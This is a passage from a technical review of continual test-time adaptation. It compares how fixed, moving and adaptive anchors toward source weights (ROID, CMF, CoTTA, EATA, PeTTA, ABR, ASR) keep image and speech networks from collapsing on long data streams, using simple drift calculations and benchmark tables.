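Lee and Chang set α and γ to 0.99, q to 0.005 and r to 1 − q. The parameter q controls how readily the anchor moves. At q = 0, Σ stays at 0, β at 1 and the anchor at θ₀, which is ROID's rule.

The uncertainty Σ in CMF depends only on the chosen constants, not on the data, so β follows the same sequence on every stream and settles near 0.94 within a few dozen steps. From then on, the anchor moves 6% of the way toward the adapted weights at each step and 1% of the way back toward θ₀. If the adapted weights are drifting slowly, these two movements balance when the anchor is about 86% of the way from θ₀ to the adapted weights. A 1% pull toward this anchor therefore moves the adapted weights only about 0.14% of the way toward θ₀, roughly a seventh as far as ROID's pull does.

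The Kalman filter also assumes that the errors in successive measurements are independent. A growing preference for one class breaks that assumption, and the filter treats the resulting steady drift as a real change. CMF has the same weakness as the mean teacher, except that CMF also moves the weights 1% of the way back toward θ₀. This return helps even on short streams. When Lee and Chang removed it by setting α to 1 in the first step, error rose on all the networks they tested.

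With ROID's loss, the moving anchor gives small but consistent gains on short streams. CMF had a lower error than ROID on three transformers and four datasets, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. With TENT's plain entropy loss, the effect varied by dataset. On ViT-B-16, letting the anchor move lowered the error from 57.4% to 56.0% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 54.5% to 60.9% on ImageNet-D109. TENT had improved the model on ImageNet-C and ruined it on ImageNet-D109, so an anchor that follows the model seems to retain both the improvement and the damage the loss causes.

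### Fixed and moving anchors on long streams

Lim and colleagues ran both methods in the same codebase on streams long enough to show this difference. All scores in the table are for a ResNet-50.

| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | ROID (fixed anchor) | CMF (moving anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 750,000 images | 18.0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-C, four corruptions, 20 visits | 3.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
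| ImageNet-D109, four styles, 20 visits | 32.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 |
| CCC-Easy | 33.9 | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| CCC-Medium | 16.9 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| CCC-Hard | 1.3 | 12.5 | 0.9 |

CMF leads on the four repeated corruptions only in later visits. On the first visit it scored 35.1%, just behind ROID's 35.3%, but by the twentieth it had reached 39.4% and ROID 38.0%. A weaker pull toward the source weights should have this effect, because each corruption returns only after 234 steps on the other three. Leaving aside what the model learns during those steps, ROID keeps about a tenth of the change it made for that corruption, and CMF keeps about two thirds. CMF can therefore build on its earlier visits, while ROID has to relearn most of what it had learned.

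On ImageNet-D109, CMF also improved, from 44.7% on the first visit to 45.5% on the last, but it stayed behind ROID throughout, so recurring conditions alone do not guarantee an advantage for a moving anchor.

On CCC-Hard, CMF ends up performing worse than the unadapted model. The failure seems to build up over the stream, because with a full reset every 1,000 steps CMF reaches 15.0%, close to ROID's 15.4% under the same resets. The updates are therefore good enough for 1,000 steps at a time, but without resets the bad ones have time to move the anchor, which then keeps the model close to the weights they produced.

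A fixed anchor isn't completely reliable on this stream either. Resets improve ROID by 2.9 points on CCC-Hard, though they hurt it slightly on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. The problem is worse with ViT-B-16, where ROID averages 14.3% on CCC-Hard, slightly below the unadapted model's 14.8%. The standard deviation is 8.2 points, so ROID's results must differ greatly from stream to stream. Resets raise its average to 25.7%. CMF scores only 1.8%. On this network, a 1% pull toward θ₀ at every step is sometimes too weak to keep the model stable, at least with ROID's learning rate.

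The comparison between ROID and CMF is unusually well controlled for this literature. Both methods use the same weighted loss, consistency loss (which penalizes different predictions for an image and an altered copy of it) and adjustment of the final predictions to the class frequencies in a batch. With q = 0, the error rates Lee and Chang report for CMF equal ROID's to the decimal. But Lim and colleagues did not run CMF with q = 0 on CCC, so some of the gap on CCC-Hard could come from other settings. Comparisons with other methods are much less controlled. EATA scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard and ROID scored 12.5%, but this gap reflects ROID's different loss as well as its anchor, and Lim and colleagues report no version of ROID without averaging.

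Whether the anchor should move depends mostly on the stream. When conditions recur and the updates are mostly right, a moving anchor retains useful changes that a fixed one would erase, but a fixed anchor is safer if the stream includes long stretches where the model is nearly always wrong. On these long streams, CMF gains at most 1.4 points over ROID, while its largest loss is 12.5 points, on CCC-Hard with ViT-B-16. A value of q between 0 and 0.005 might keep some of the gain with less risk, but neither study tested one on a long stream.

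### Speech recognition

Lee and Chang also used CMF on two speech transcription networks pre-trained on recordings of people reading books aloud. They adapted the networks to TED talks and to CommonVoice, about 25 hours of volunteers reading Wikipedia sentences. They adapted the biases in the attention layers, because earlier work had found that adapting the normalization parameters made little difference. They compared CMF with SUTA, a speech adaptation method that normally resets to θ₀ for every utterance. The scores are word error rates, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

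| Word error rate (%) | TED, smaller network | TED, larger network | CommonVoice, smaller network | CommonVoice, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 12.2 | 8.5 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| SUTA without resets | 67.7 | 66.1 | 120.9 | 130.3 |
| SUTA, reset for every utterance | 12.0 | 8.0 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| CMF | 11.8 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 18.7 |

SUTA fails badly when its updates accumulate, while CMF adapts continuously and slightly outperforms the version of SUTA that resets for every utterance. So averaging can stabilize other kinds of network and other sets of weights. But this is weak evidence that a moving anchor helps, because Lee and Chang lowered α to 0.8 for speech. If γ is also 0.8, as their rule of keeping the two equal implies, the anchor settles only about 6% of the way from θ₀ to the adapted weights, and a change to the weights shrinks by half in about three updates. CMF would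 then have a strong, nearly fixed anchor, which may be why its error rates are so close to those of SUTA with resets.

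## A common calculation of how strongly each anchor pulls

Random restoration, squared penalties and weight ensembling all shrink the drift at every step, so a simplified model can be used to compare their strengths on one scale. The model is illustrative and does not describe a real network. It follows a single weight with drift d from its source value and assumes that every gradient step adds the same amount u to d. Without an anchor, the drift after t steps is tu.

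### The same average pull from different rules

Averaging with the source weights after each step gives

d ← α(d + u)

The pull grows with the drift until it cancels the push at d = αu/(1 − α), which is 99u at ROID's α of 0.99. The drift reaches half of that value in 69 steps and 99% of it in 459.

Under restoration, the weight returns to d = 0 with probability p and otherwise moves to d + u. The mean drift after the step is therefore (1 − p) times the sum of the old mean and u, which is the averaging rule with 1 − p in place of α. CoTTA's p of 0.01 gives the same mean drift of 99u.

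Individual weights vary widely, though, because each has drifted by u times the number of steps since its last restoration. Once the process settles, about 1% of the weights are exactly at their source values, half have drifted by 68u or less, and 5% have drifted by more than 300u. The standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p times u, or 99.5u, slightly more than the mean.

This scatter matters little for a sum of small effects from 10,000 weights, since the sum varies by only about 1%. It matters more if the damage from each weight is proportional to its squared drift, as in the Gaussian approximation behind the Fisher penalty. For the same mean drift, the mean squared drift is about twice as large under restoration as under averaging, so restoration would do about twice the damage.

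A squared penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² has the gradient 2λd for each weight. One plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

d ← (1 − 2ηλ)d + u

With 2ηλ = 0.01, the drift settles at 100u instead of 99u, because the penalty shrinks the existing drift but not the newest step. Dividing the learning rate used with averaging by α removes this difference.

The table compares the rules at a pull of 1% per step. It also includes random steps of typical size s that are equally likely to go either way. The two run lengths are roughly those of the shorter ImageNet-C stream and a full CCC stream.

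| | No anchor | Averaging | Restoration | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drift after 1,170 steady steps | 1,170u | 99u | 99u | 100u |
| Mean drift after 117,000 steady steps | 117,000u | 99u | 99u | 100u |
| Standard deviation between weights under steady steps | 0 | 0 | 99.5u | 0 |
| Standard deviation after 117,000 random steps | 342s | 7.0s | 9.9s | 7.1s |

A Fisher penalty follows the same rule with a different rate for each weight, 2ηβω in EATA's notation. The two invented weights from the earlier EATA example have importances of 0.0045 and 0.00005, with β = 2,000. If η is 0.00025, the penalty removes 0.45% of the first weight's drift per step and 0.005% of the second's. Their drifts settle at about 222u and 20,000u, and the second takes almost 14,000 steps to get halfway there, so the penalty would barely affect it on a short stream. If a weight is so important that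 2ηβω exceeds 2, each step moves it past its source value to a point further away than where it started. Averaging cannot overshoot in this way.

### How far the anchor lets a weight adapt

A steady push is too simple for useful learning, because the push should fade as the weight approaches its best value for the new data. Suppose that this value is a distance m from the source value. Let the new data's loss be ½h(d − m)² and the anchor's be ½kd², where h and k are the curvatures, or how steeply each loss rises away from its minimum. The two forces balance at

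d = m · h/(h + k)

The weight stops a fraction h/(h + k) of the way to its new optimum. If k is a ninth of h, the weight goes 90% of the way and gets 99% of the possible reduction in loss. If the curvatures are equal, it goes halfway and gets 75%. For the important weight in the earlier EATA example, k was nine times h, and the weight went only 10% of the way. An anchor therefore has little effect on weights that the new data constrains strongly, and prevents most of the adaptation in weights with a weak but useful signal.

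For a squared penalty, k is 2λ. For averaging, it is (1 − α)/(αη), so the same α anchors more strongly at a lower learning rate. With α at 0.99, k is about 10 when η is 0.001 and about 101 when η is 0.0001. Comparing methods by α alone can be misleading. In the single-corruption test by Marsden and colleagues, the pull was five times the learning rate, so k was about 5 in both runs. In this model, the stronger pull in the run with the higher learning rate would make a weight settle sooner, but at the same value.

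Restoration gives the weights the same mean position as averaging but spreads them out. If ηh and p are both 0.01, the weights end up spread almost evenly between their source values and their new optima. This achieves about 66% of the possible reduction in loss, compared with 75% under averaging.

Stopping short of the optimum can help accuracy, because the optimum in this calculation is that of the unsupervised loss and may lie beyond the weights that give the best accuracy. If accuracy is best at m/2, an anchor with k = h puts the weight exactly there. This may be part of the reason that weight ensembling improves accuracy even on streams too short for collapse.

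### When self-training amplifies the drift

The calculation so far has no feedback loop. To add one, suppose that self-training increases the existing drift by a fraction g per step. Under averaging,

d ← α(1 + g)d

The drift shrinks only if α(1 + g) is below 1, which requires the amplification g to be less than (1 − α)/α, or 1.01% at α = 0.99. With a squared penalty, the drift shrinks when g is less than 2ηλ.

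A two-class example shows where g comes from. Suppose that the drifting weight adds directly to the raw score for "cat" on every image, and that the loss is entropy. For an image that the source model finds completely undecided, a small bias of d gives the entropy a slope of −d/4, so each gradient step increases the bias by a fraction η/4. Confident images shrink the bias if they are evenly split between cats and dogs, because a bias toward "cat" makes the dog predictions less certain, and the gradient that restores their certainty outweighs the gradient from the cat images. Images switch from increasing the bias to shrinking it at a confidence of about 82%. So g is positive when uncertain images dominate, which is when an anchor is most needed, and a filter such as EATA's lowers g by removing those images.

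An anchor that is only slightly too weak can appear to work on a short stream. With α at 0.99 and g at 1.02%, the drift grows by a factor of 1.000098 per step, which adds up to a 12% increase over 1,170 steps and a nearly 100,000-fold increase over 117,000. A real network would have failed long before then, and the amplification would no longer be linear. Even an anchor strong enough to limit the drift allows more of it when there is some amplification. Under a steady push, the drift settles at 99u without amplification and at 196u when g is 0.5%.

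With restoration, the mean drift has the same 1.01% limit, but the limit for the mean squared drift is about half as high. Above that lower limit, the mean squared drift grows without bound because some weights happen to go unrestored for a long time. The lower limit applies if each weight amplifies its own drift. If the feedback works through predictions that depend on thousands of weights, the random differences between weights largely cancel out and the limit moves back toward 1.01%.

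The same setting, k, therefore controls both stability and plasticity. A larger k withstands faster amplification of errors but also stops every useful change sooner. Ideally, the pull would be strong only where self-training amplifies errors, but Fisher importance instead measures how much a weight matters to the source predictions. The amplification also varies along the stream. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, address this by detecting when a model is heading for collapse and adjusting its adaptation.

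### ReservoirTTA's bounds

*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal theory, meant to explain why these anchors help and what limits them when a method keeps only one set of adapted weights. The paper's own method keeps a separate set for each kind of shift it detects.

They define a stability region around θ*, the weights that would minimize the labelled loss on the new data. It contains all weights within a distance β of θ*, and beyond it the model collapses if adaptation continues. They then calculate how widely the adapted weights vary. If V is the average variance of the gradient and its noise is independent from step to step, the variance of the weights after t steps of plain adaptation is about

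Var(θₜ) ≈ tη²V

Filtering out unreliable samples lowers V, but the variance still grows with t. Averaging with the source weights keeps it below a fixed limit:

Var(θₜ) < η²V · α²/(1 − α²)

At α = 0.99 the last factor is 49, the square of the 7.0 values in the table above. Vray and colleagues treat a Fisher penalty as averaging with α = 1 − 2λωη for each weight. Their proof omits that averaging, unlike a penalty, also shrinks the newest gradient step, but the rescaled learning rate corrects for this.

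The variance then limits the probability of leaving the stability region:

Pr(‖θₜ − θ*‖ > β) ≤ Var(θₜ)/(β − ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)²

Suppose the margin in the denominator, before squaring, is 20 times the typical random step. Averaging then keeps the probability of leaving the region below about 12% at any given step. Without an anchor, the upper limit on this probability passes 100% after 400 steps and is no longer useful. This doesn't prove that the model leaves the region, because the actual probability can stay low while the upper limit rises.

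The result depends on strong assumptions: the source model starts inside the stability region, the expected weights converge to θ*, and they are always closer to θ* than θ₀ is. An anchored model generally violates the convergence assumption because it stops short of its optimum, a bias toward the source model that Vray and colleagues acknowledge in a separate remark. However, their proof uses only the assumption that the expected weights are closer to θ* than θ₀ is, which still holds for a weight that stops partway to θ*.

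A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the expected weights approach θ*. This rules out a model that learns steadily from its own mistakes, as happens in the feedback loop. The bounds cover random error, but not the systematic error represented by the steady push u and the amplification g. The assumption is also in some tension with the formula for linear growth, which leaves out any force that brings the weights back toward θ*. Such a force would usually limit the variance of the weights even without an anchor.

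Vray and colleagues also ran the methods through 20 rounds of the 15 corruptions. Their version of CoTTA updates only the normalization parameters.

| Error in the first and twentieth rounds (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.3, 87.8 | 61.4, 99.0 | 62.6, 99.5 |
| ETA (filter only) | 17.8, 30.9 | 32.0, 37.6 | 60.0, 59.4 |
| EATA (filter and Fisher penalty) | 17.5, 17.8 | 30.5, 30.5 | 57.5, 55.9 |
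| ROID (averaging) | 17.8, 17.7 | 29.5, 29.3 | 56.1, 55.5 |
| CoTTA | 18.8, 22.4 | 35.1, 65.5 | 67.6, 62.7 |

The flat results for EATA and ROID are consistent with bounded drift, and ETA's decline on the CIFAR streams fits the prediction that filtering slows the drift's growth without bounding it. But a steady push would give the same pattern, so the results can't show whether random or systematic error harms the models. CoTTA's restoration at p = 0.01 gives the same average pull as ROID's averaging, yet on CIFAR100-C CoTTA's error nearly doubled while ROID's barely changed. The two methods use different losses, which produce different values of u and g, so the strength of the pull alone does not determine whether a model stays stable.

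The theory also includes a case that anchoring cannot solve. If the optima for two successive shifts are further apart than the stability radius of the second, a model that adapts well to the first shift starts the second outside its stability region. Vray and colleagues therefore argue for keeping separate weights for different shifts. Adding ReservoirTTA lowered the error in the twentieth ImageNet-C round from 55.9% to 51.0% for EATA and from 55.5% to 52.1% for ROID. The gain fits their argument, but separate weights would also help if the optima were close together. With 5,000 images per corruption and 64 per batch, ROID takes 1,092 steps on other corruptions before a given corruption returns, and by then it keeps less than 0.002% of the change it made for that corruption.

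### What a single weight leaves out

In a real network, changing one weight alters the gradients of the others. The network therefore has many rates of amplification, one for each combination of weights that tends to grow together, and the anchor's pull has to exceed the fastest of them.

The optimizer also changes the numbers. With momentum, each step includes part of the previous steps. At the common setting of 0.9, a constant gradient eventually moves a weight ten times as far per step as it would under plain gradient descent. Resetting a weight doesn't by itself clear its stored momentum, so the weight may immediately start moving in the same direction again.

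Wang and colleagues used Adam for CoTTA on the CIFAR streams, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant gradient moves the weight by about 0.001 per step, whatever its size. With p at 0.01, the mean drift would settle near 0.1, a substantial change for many network weights. Averaging and restoration act after the optimizer's step, so they still remove the same share of the drift. But Adam divides a penalty's gradient along with the rest of the loss gradient, which weakens the pull on weights with large gradients. Penalties and averaging are therefore no longer equivalent under Adam. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter had earlier shown the same for weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero instead of θ₀.

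A limit on drift doesn't guarantee accuracy. The calculation gives a distance from θ₀, but a network may tolerate a large change in one direction and fail after a small change in another. Accuracy near θ₀ is also only as good as the source model's, which is close to zero for a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard.

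## Adjusting the strength of the anchor during adaptation

The single-weight calculation shows why one fixed strength rarely suits a whole stream. Suppose that self-training amplifies the drift by 2% per step on heavy noise and by 0.2% on light fog. Averaging in 2.5% of the source weights at every step would keep the model stable on both, but 0.3% would be enough on fog. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a loss curvature h of 5, a weight would move 62% of the way to its new optimum under the weaker pull and only 16% under the stronger one.

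The anchor's strength can't be tuned in advance, because the deployed system has no labelled data from the shifts it will meet. Several methods therefore adjust the strength while the model runs. They differ in the signal they use, the setting they change and the weights they pull the model toward.

### A two-class model of collapse

Hoang and colleagues based their method, PeTTA (persistent test-time adaptation), on a simplified model of how self-training fails. The data are single numbers from two classes, which are normally distributed around μ₀ and μ₁ and make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the stream. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each number to the class that makes it more likely. It then moves each class's estimated mean a fraction a of the way toward the average of its newly assigned numbers. This update imitates a mean teacher with momentum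 1 − a.

Hoang and colleagues represent a hard stream by making the classifier label some class 1 points as 0, but never the reverse. A share ε of the points labelled 0 then belongs to class 1. The true class 0 points make up the other 1 − ε, so the classifier gives label 0 to a share p₀/(1 − ε) of the stream. With equal classes, this share is 56% when ε is 0.1. It reaches 100%, which is collapse, exactly when ε reaches p₁.

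Let D be the distance between the true means, and d the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to μ₁. At the start, d equals D. The main theorem gives the change in d at each step:

dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ a p₀ (D − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ))

The estimate for class 0 moves toward class 1 whenever ε exceeds 1 − d/D. If ε stays constant, the estimate slows to a stop at d = (1 − ε)D. With true means of 0 and 2 and ε fixed at 0.1, the estimate for class 0 moves gradually from 0 to 0.2.

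So the theorem doesn't prove that a steady rate of wrong labels leads to collapse. A corollary gives ε > 1 − d/D, sustained for long enough, as a sufficient condition, but the constant ε of 0.1 meets it at every step and the model doesn't collapse. Collapse also requires ε to keep rising until it reaches p₁. Hoang and colleagues assume that it does, which is plausible because an estimate that moves toward class 1 captures more class 1 points. When they flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step in a simulation of 6,000 points, the two classes merged into one that covered all the data. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

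The theorem gives little guidance on how strong an anchor should be. Its bound contains the update rate a but no penalty, and a smaller a slows the movement without changing where it ends. The distance D also drops out of the bound once d is measured as a fraction of D, so similar classes are at greater risk only because the classifier confuses them more often. This risk appears in real networks. A collapsed CIFAR-10 model labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane".

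### How PeTTA sets its strength

Without true labels, ε is unknown, so PeTTA measures how far the network's features have moved. These are the values that enter the final classification layer. Before deployment, PeTTA computes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of every feature j for each class, using source-like images. During adaptation it keeps a running mean mⱼ over the images that the model assigns to the class. The divergence for that class is

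γ = 1 − exp(−Σ (mⱼ − μⱼ)²/σⱼ²)

where the sum runs over the features. PeTTA averages γ over the classes predicted in the current batch and uses the result to set two strengths:

λₜ = γλ₀ and aₜ = (1 − γ)a₀

Here λ is the weight of a penalty on the student's distance from θ₀, and a is the rate at which the teacher follows the student. On the corruption benchmarks, λ₀ is 10 and a₀ is 0.001. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the penalty weight from 2 to 9 and slows the teacher from 80% to 10% of its normal rate.

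PeTTA also has a fixed-weight anchor loss, which pulls the student's predicted probabilities toward those of the source model on the same images. The rest of PeTTA comes from RoTTA, an earlier teacher–student method with fixed settings, which stores 64 recent images balanced across the predicted classes and averages the normalization statistics over time.

The divergence γ depends on the images as well as the weights. Heavy noise shifts the features of a frozen source model too, so PeTTA applies the strongest anchor on severe shifts even before the weights have drifted. A strong anchor is useful there because pseudo-labels are wrong most often under severe shifts, but those are also the shifts where adaptation could help the model most.

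On a large network, γ may jump to nearly 1 after a small shift instead of rising gradually with the size of the shift. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, so if each running mean moves by just 0.05 standard deviations, the sum is 5.1 and γ is 0.994.

The stored statistics take more preparation than EATA's penalty. For a ResNet-50, ImageNet's 1,000 classes require about 4.1 million numbers, compared with EATA's 53,000 importance values. The images used to compute the statistics can be unlabelled, and a modest sample is enough. When Hoang and colleagues used a quarter of the ImageNet validation set, the error on ImageNet-C rose from 60.5% to 61.4%.

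### Twenty visits to the same corruptions

Hoang and colleagues tested PeTTA on streams that repeat all 15 corruptions 20 times. Neighbouring images in these streams tend to share a class, as they would in footage from a real camera, which makes the updates more one-sided. TRIBE is another recent teacher-based method.

| Error on the first and twentieth visits (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
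|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6, 70.3 | 35.5, 84.5 | 68.3, 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3, 18.0 | 33.8, 44.9 | 63.6, 99.9 |
| ROID | 72.7, 72.7 | 76.4, 76.0 | 62.7, 62.5 |
| PeTTA | 24.3, 23.0 | 35.8, 35.2 | 65.3, 60.2 |

PeTTA is the only one of these methods that beats the unadapted model throughout on all three datasets. TRIBE has a much lower error on CIFAR10-C over 20 visits, but it deteriorated when Hoang and colleagues extended the run to 40. ROID's fixed anchor is just as stable as PeTTA's. Its error on the CIFAR streams is high from the first visit, probably because it estimates normalization statistics from batches that a few classes dominate, so those results are weak evidence about its anchor. On ImageNet-C, where this problem matters less, PeTTA's average error is 1.9 points lower than ROID's.

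Resetting RoTTA to θ₀ after each full cycle of corruptions gave average errors of 24.8%, 35.4% and 67.6% on the three datasets, compared with 22.8%, 35.1% and 60.5% for PeTTA. The clear gain is on ImageNet-C. (The "RDumb" baseline in these experiments resets every 1,000 images, 64 times as often as the original, which makes it look worse than it should.)

PeTTA also had a lower average error than the unadapted model on a CCC-Medium stream of 5.1 million images, at 64% against 83%. However, Lim and colleagues measured an error of 80.7% for PeTTA (19.3% accuracy) with the same stream settings.

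### Whether the changing strength is what helps

The error in the ablation is the mean over the 20 visits. In the DomainNet setup used here, a model trained on photographs has to recognize clipart, paintings and sketches.

| Mean error (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = λ₀ | 42.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
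| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Variable penalty | 27.1 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 92.7 |
| Variable penalty and teacher rate | 23.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 75.7 |
| Variable penalty and anchor loss | 26.2 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| Complete PeTTA | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

The anchor loss, whose strength is constant, accounts for most of PeTTA's reduction in error on three of the four datasets. By itself it achieves 87% of the reduction on CIFAR10-C and DomainNet, 77% on ImageNet-C, and 23% on CIFAR100-C.

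On CIFAR10-C, varying the penalty gives 27.1% error, against 42.0% with a fixed penalty. This is odd, because γ never exceeds 1, so the variable penalty is never stronger than the fixed one. A constant penalty of a tenth of λ₀ also failed, with 43.3% error. Perhaps a constant penalty interferes with useful early learning and makes the model perform worse later, but the per-visit errors don't show this, since the two versions have almost the same error on the third visit. On ImageNet-C, varying the penalty alone made no real difference.

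No version combines the anchor loss with a fixed penalty, so the results don't show whether varying λ helps in the complete method. The variable teacher rate has better support, because adding it to the other components lowers the error on every dataset, by 0.3 to 3.4 points.

PeTTA tolerates a wide range of λ₀. Values from 1 to 100 changed its error by at most 1.9 points on the three corruption sets. How it measures distance from θ₀ can matter more. On ImageNet-C, a penalty based on the angle between the two weight vectors gave 60.5% error, and one based on squared distance gave 70.8%. Weighting the penalties by Fisher importance gave no consistent benefit. It raised the error to 63.8% with the angle penalty and lowered it to 70.0% with the squared-distance penalty.

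### Strengths that differ between layers

A method can also vary the anchor's strength across layers. Sungha Choi and colleagues introduced shift-agnostic weight regularization in 2022, which penalizes each layer's departure from its pre-trained weights by an amount that depends on how sensitive the layer is to changes in the data. Lim and colleagues mention another method that sets the penalty by the layer's depth.

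There is a good case for anchoring the layers near the output more firmly than those near the input. Lim and colleagues cite earlier findings that damage from wrong labels starts in the layers near the output. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learn Faster and Remember More* that shifts such as bad weather mainly alter low-level features, which the early layers should adjust.

Layer-wise auto-weighting, which Junyoung Park and colleagues published in 2024, gives each layer its own learning rate instead. Under weight averaging, a lower learning rate also strengthens the anchor, as the earlier calculation showed. Without a pull toward θ₀, a lower rate only slows the drift. In the runs by Lim and colleagues, the method ended far below the unadapted model on CCC, with accuracies of 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2% at the three levels. On ten orderings of the 750,000-image ImageNet-C stream, its accuracy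 ranged from 1.1% to 24.7%. Lim and colleagues did not test layer-wise penalties, so these results are not evidence against such penalties.

### Mixing in source weights when labels flip

Adaptive-and-Balanced Re-initialization, or ABR, corrects the weights only occasionally, making one large change each time. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, base the method on label flips, which are images that the current model and the model from the previous step classify differently. ABR weights each flip by the current confidence times the rise in confidence. If the model was 50% confident before the flip and is 90% confident after it, the flip adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. ABR sums these values and smooths the total over time to get LFₜ.

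It then compares LFₜ with the lowest value so far, LF_min, which occurred at step t_min. A correction follows when

(LFₜ − LF_min)/(t − t_min) > β/√(t − t_min)

The left side is the average slope since the minimum. The threshold on the right falls over time so that ABR does not miss a slow rise after a long stable period. β is 0.000002 on every dataset, far smaller than a single flip of 0.36. With the formula as printed, almost any confident flip would trigger a correction, so the paper probably omits some further scaling of the signal.

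The correction mixes the adapted weights with the source weights:

θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ, where λ = LFₜ/(LFₜ + LF_min)

If flips have risen to three times their minimum, λ is 0.75. For positive values of LFₜ and LF_min, λ always exceeds one half, because a correction happens only when LFₜ is above LF_min. These corrections are large compared with ROID's 1% per step. ROID would need 138 averaging steps, with no new gradient steps in between, to remove 75% of the drift.

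Wang and colleagues tested the timing of resets by running RPL, a self-training method, with full resets at different points. Resetting just after the sharp rise in flips preserved later accuracy better than resetting earlier or later.

ABR builds on EATA and reached 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7% accuracy on CCC-Easy, Medium and Hard, compared with 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% for RDumb. The gain could come from better timing, from keeping part of what the model has learned, or from both, and Wang and colleagues report no version that separates the two effects. Combining their scores with those from other codebases is also unsafe, because they list EATA at 8.7% on CCC-Hard, whereas Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%.

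### Pulling toward past adapted weights

Source weights are a poor anchor when the source model is nearly always wrong. ASR, the partial-reset method of Lim and colleagues, therefore uses its Fisher-weighted penalty to pull the model toward an average of its own past weights instead. ASR updates this average at each reset.

The strength depends on φ, the share of images in the batch on which the source model and the current model predict different classes:

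λ = λ₀φ²

With λ₀ set to 5, the penalty has a weight of 0.2 when the models disagree on 20% of the images and 4.05 when they disagree on 90%. Lim and colleagues treat disagreement as a measure of how far the new data is from the source data. They reason that the model has a greater need for what it learned from earlier shifts when the new shift is a distant one.

This penalty would not be an anchor on its own, because it is ASR's partial resets that keep the weights near θ₀. The averages start at zero, and the published update does not correct for this. The target is therefore only a tenth of the averaged weights after the first reset, and it takes 22 resets to pass 90%. The importance values start equally small, so the pull toward this poor early target is weak.

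Lim and colleagues compared several rules for the strength, with ASR built on ROID and one stream at each CCC level:

| Accuracy (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 | 37.8 |
| λ = 5 throughout | 51.1 | 42.3 | 20.3 | 37.9 |
| λ = 5(1 − φ)² | 51.2 | 42.3 | 20.4 | 38.0 |
| λ = 5φ | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.3 | 38.3 |
| λ = 5φ² | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 38.3 |

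Fixing the penalty's strength lowers accuracy almost as much as removing the penalty. Nearly all of the adaptive penalty's benefit is on CCC-Hard. The rule 5(1 − φ)² reverses the adaptive rule by pulling hardest when the models agree, and it still does slightly better than the fixed penalty. But the fixed value of 5 is the maximum of the adaptive range. A constant of 2 or 3 was not tested and might have done better, so some of the advantage of varying λ could come from a weaker average pull.

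The differences may also depend on the stream. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on another CCC-Hard stream only from 22.51% to 22.50%, but Lim and colleagues report substantial losses on several others.

The penalty has a clearer effect when the same conditions recur. On the twentieth visit to the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions, ASR built on ETA scored 39.1% with the penalty and 36.3% without it. ASR built on ROID scored 43.0% with the penalty and 41.2% without it. Without the penalty, the ETA version reached 37.5% by the tenth visit and then declined, which is consistent with resets erasing knowledge the model still needed.

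BEE, a method by Yang and colleagues, also returns to past weights, but only after a sudden spike in a loss that compares the student's internal features with the teacher's. Such a spike usually means that the domain has changed. BEE saves a copy of the student at regular intervals, and after a spike it merges the student with the copies whose predictions differ most from the student's, on the assumption that they retain information the student has lost. This helps if the student has degraded and the saved copies have not. But the predictions of a copy saved during a period of collapse will also differ sharply from a healthy student's, and BEE may select it for that reason.

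### Signals from a model that is already failing

All these methods get their signals from the model whose failure they are supposed to prevent. Comparisons with a fixed source reference seem the most reliable. In the PeTTA ablations, γ rose rapidly to its maximum in every version that collapsed. But γ may miss some failures, because PeTTA sorts features by the model's own predictions. If drift gave every image the features of a typical source cat, the running mean for "cat" would match the stored one and γ would be close to zero. Hoang and colleagues report no such case.

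PeTTA's response to a correct warning is the greater worry. At γ = 0.99, the teacher's update rate falls to 0.00001, so the teacher would need about 69,000 steps to move halfway to a stationary student. This slow rate protects a good teacher from a bad student, but it also delays the repair of a collapsed teacher, even when the penalty and the anchor loss have brought the student back. PeTTA therefore has to act before the teacher collapses. Hoang and colleagues say that only a reset can rescue a collapsed model.

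Disagreement with the source model, φ, also stays high after a collapse, since a model that predicts one class for every image rarely matches the source model's predictions. Successful adaptation raises φ too. On CCC-Hard, ASR's accuracy is about 21% and the source model's is about 1%, so the two must disagree on at least 20% of the images, and probably on many more because they make different mistakes. A high φ therefore doesn't show whether the model has adapted well or collapsed. It strengthens the pull toward past weights in both cases, and the benefit depends on ASR having reset the model before bad weights dominated the average.

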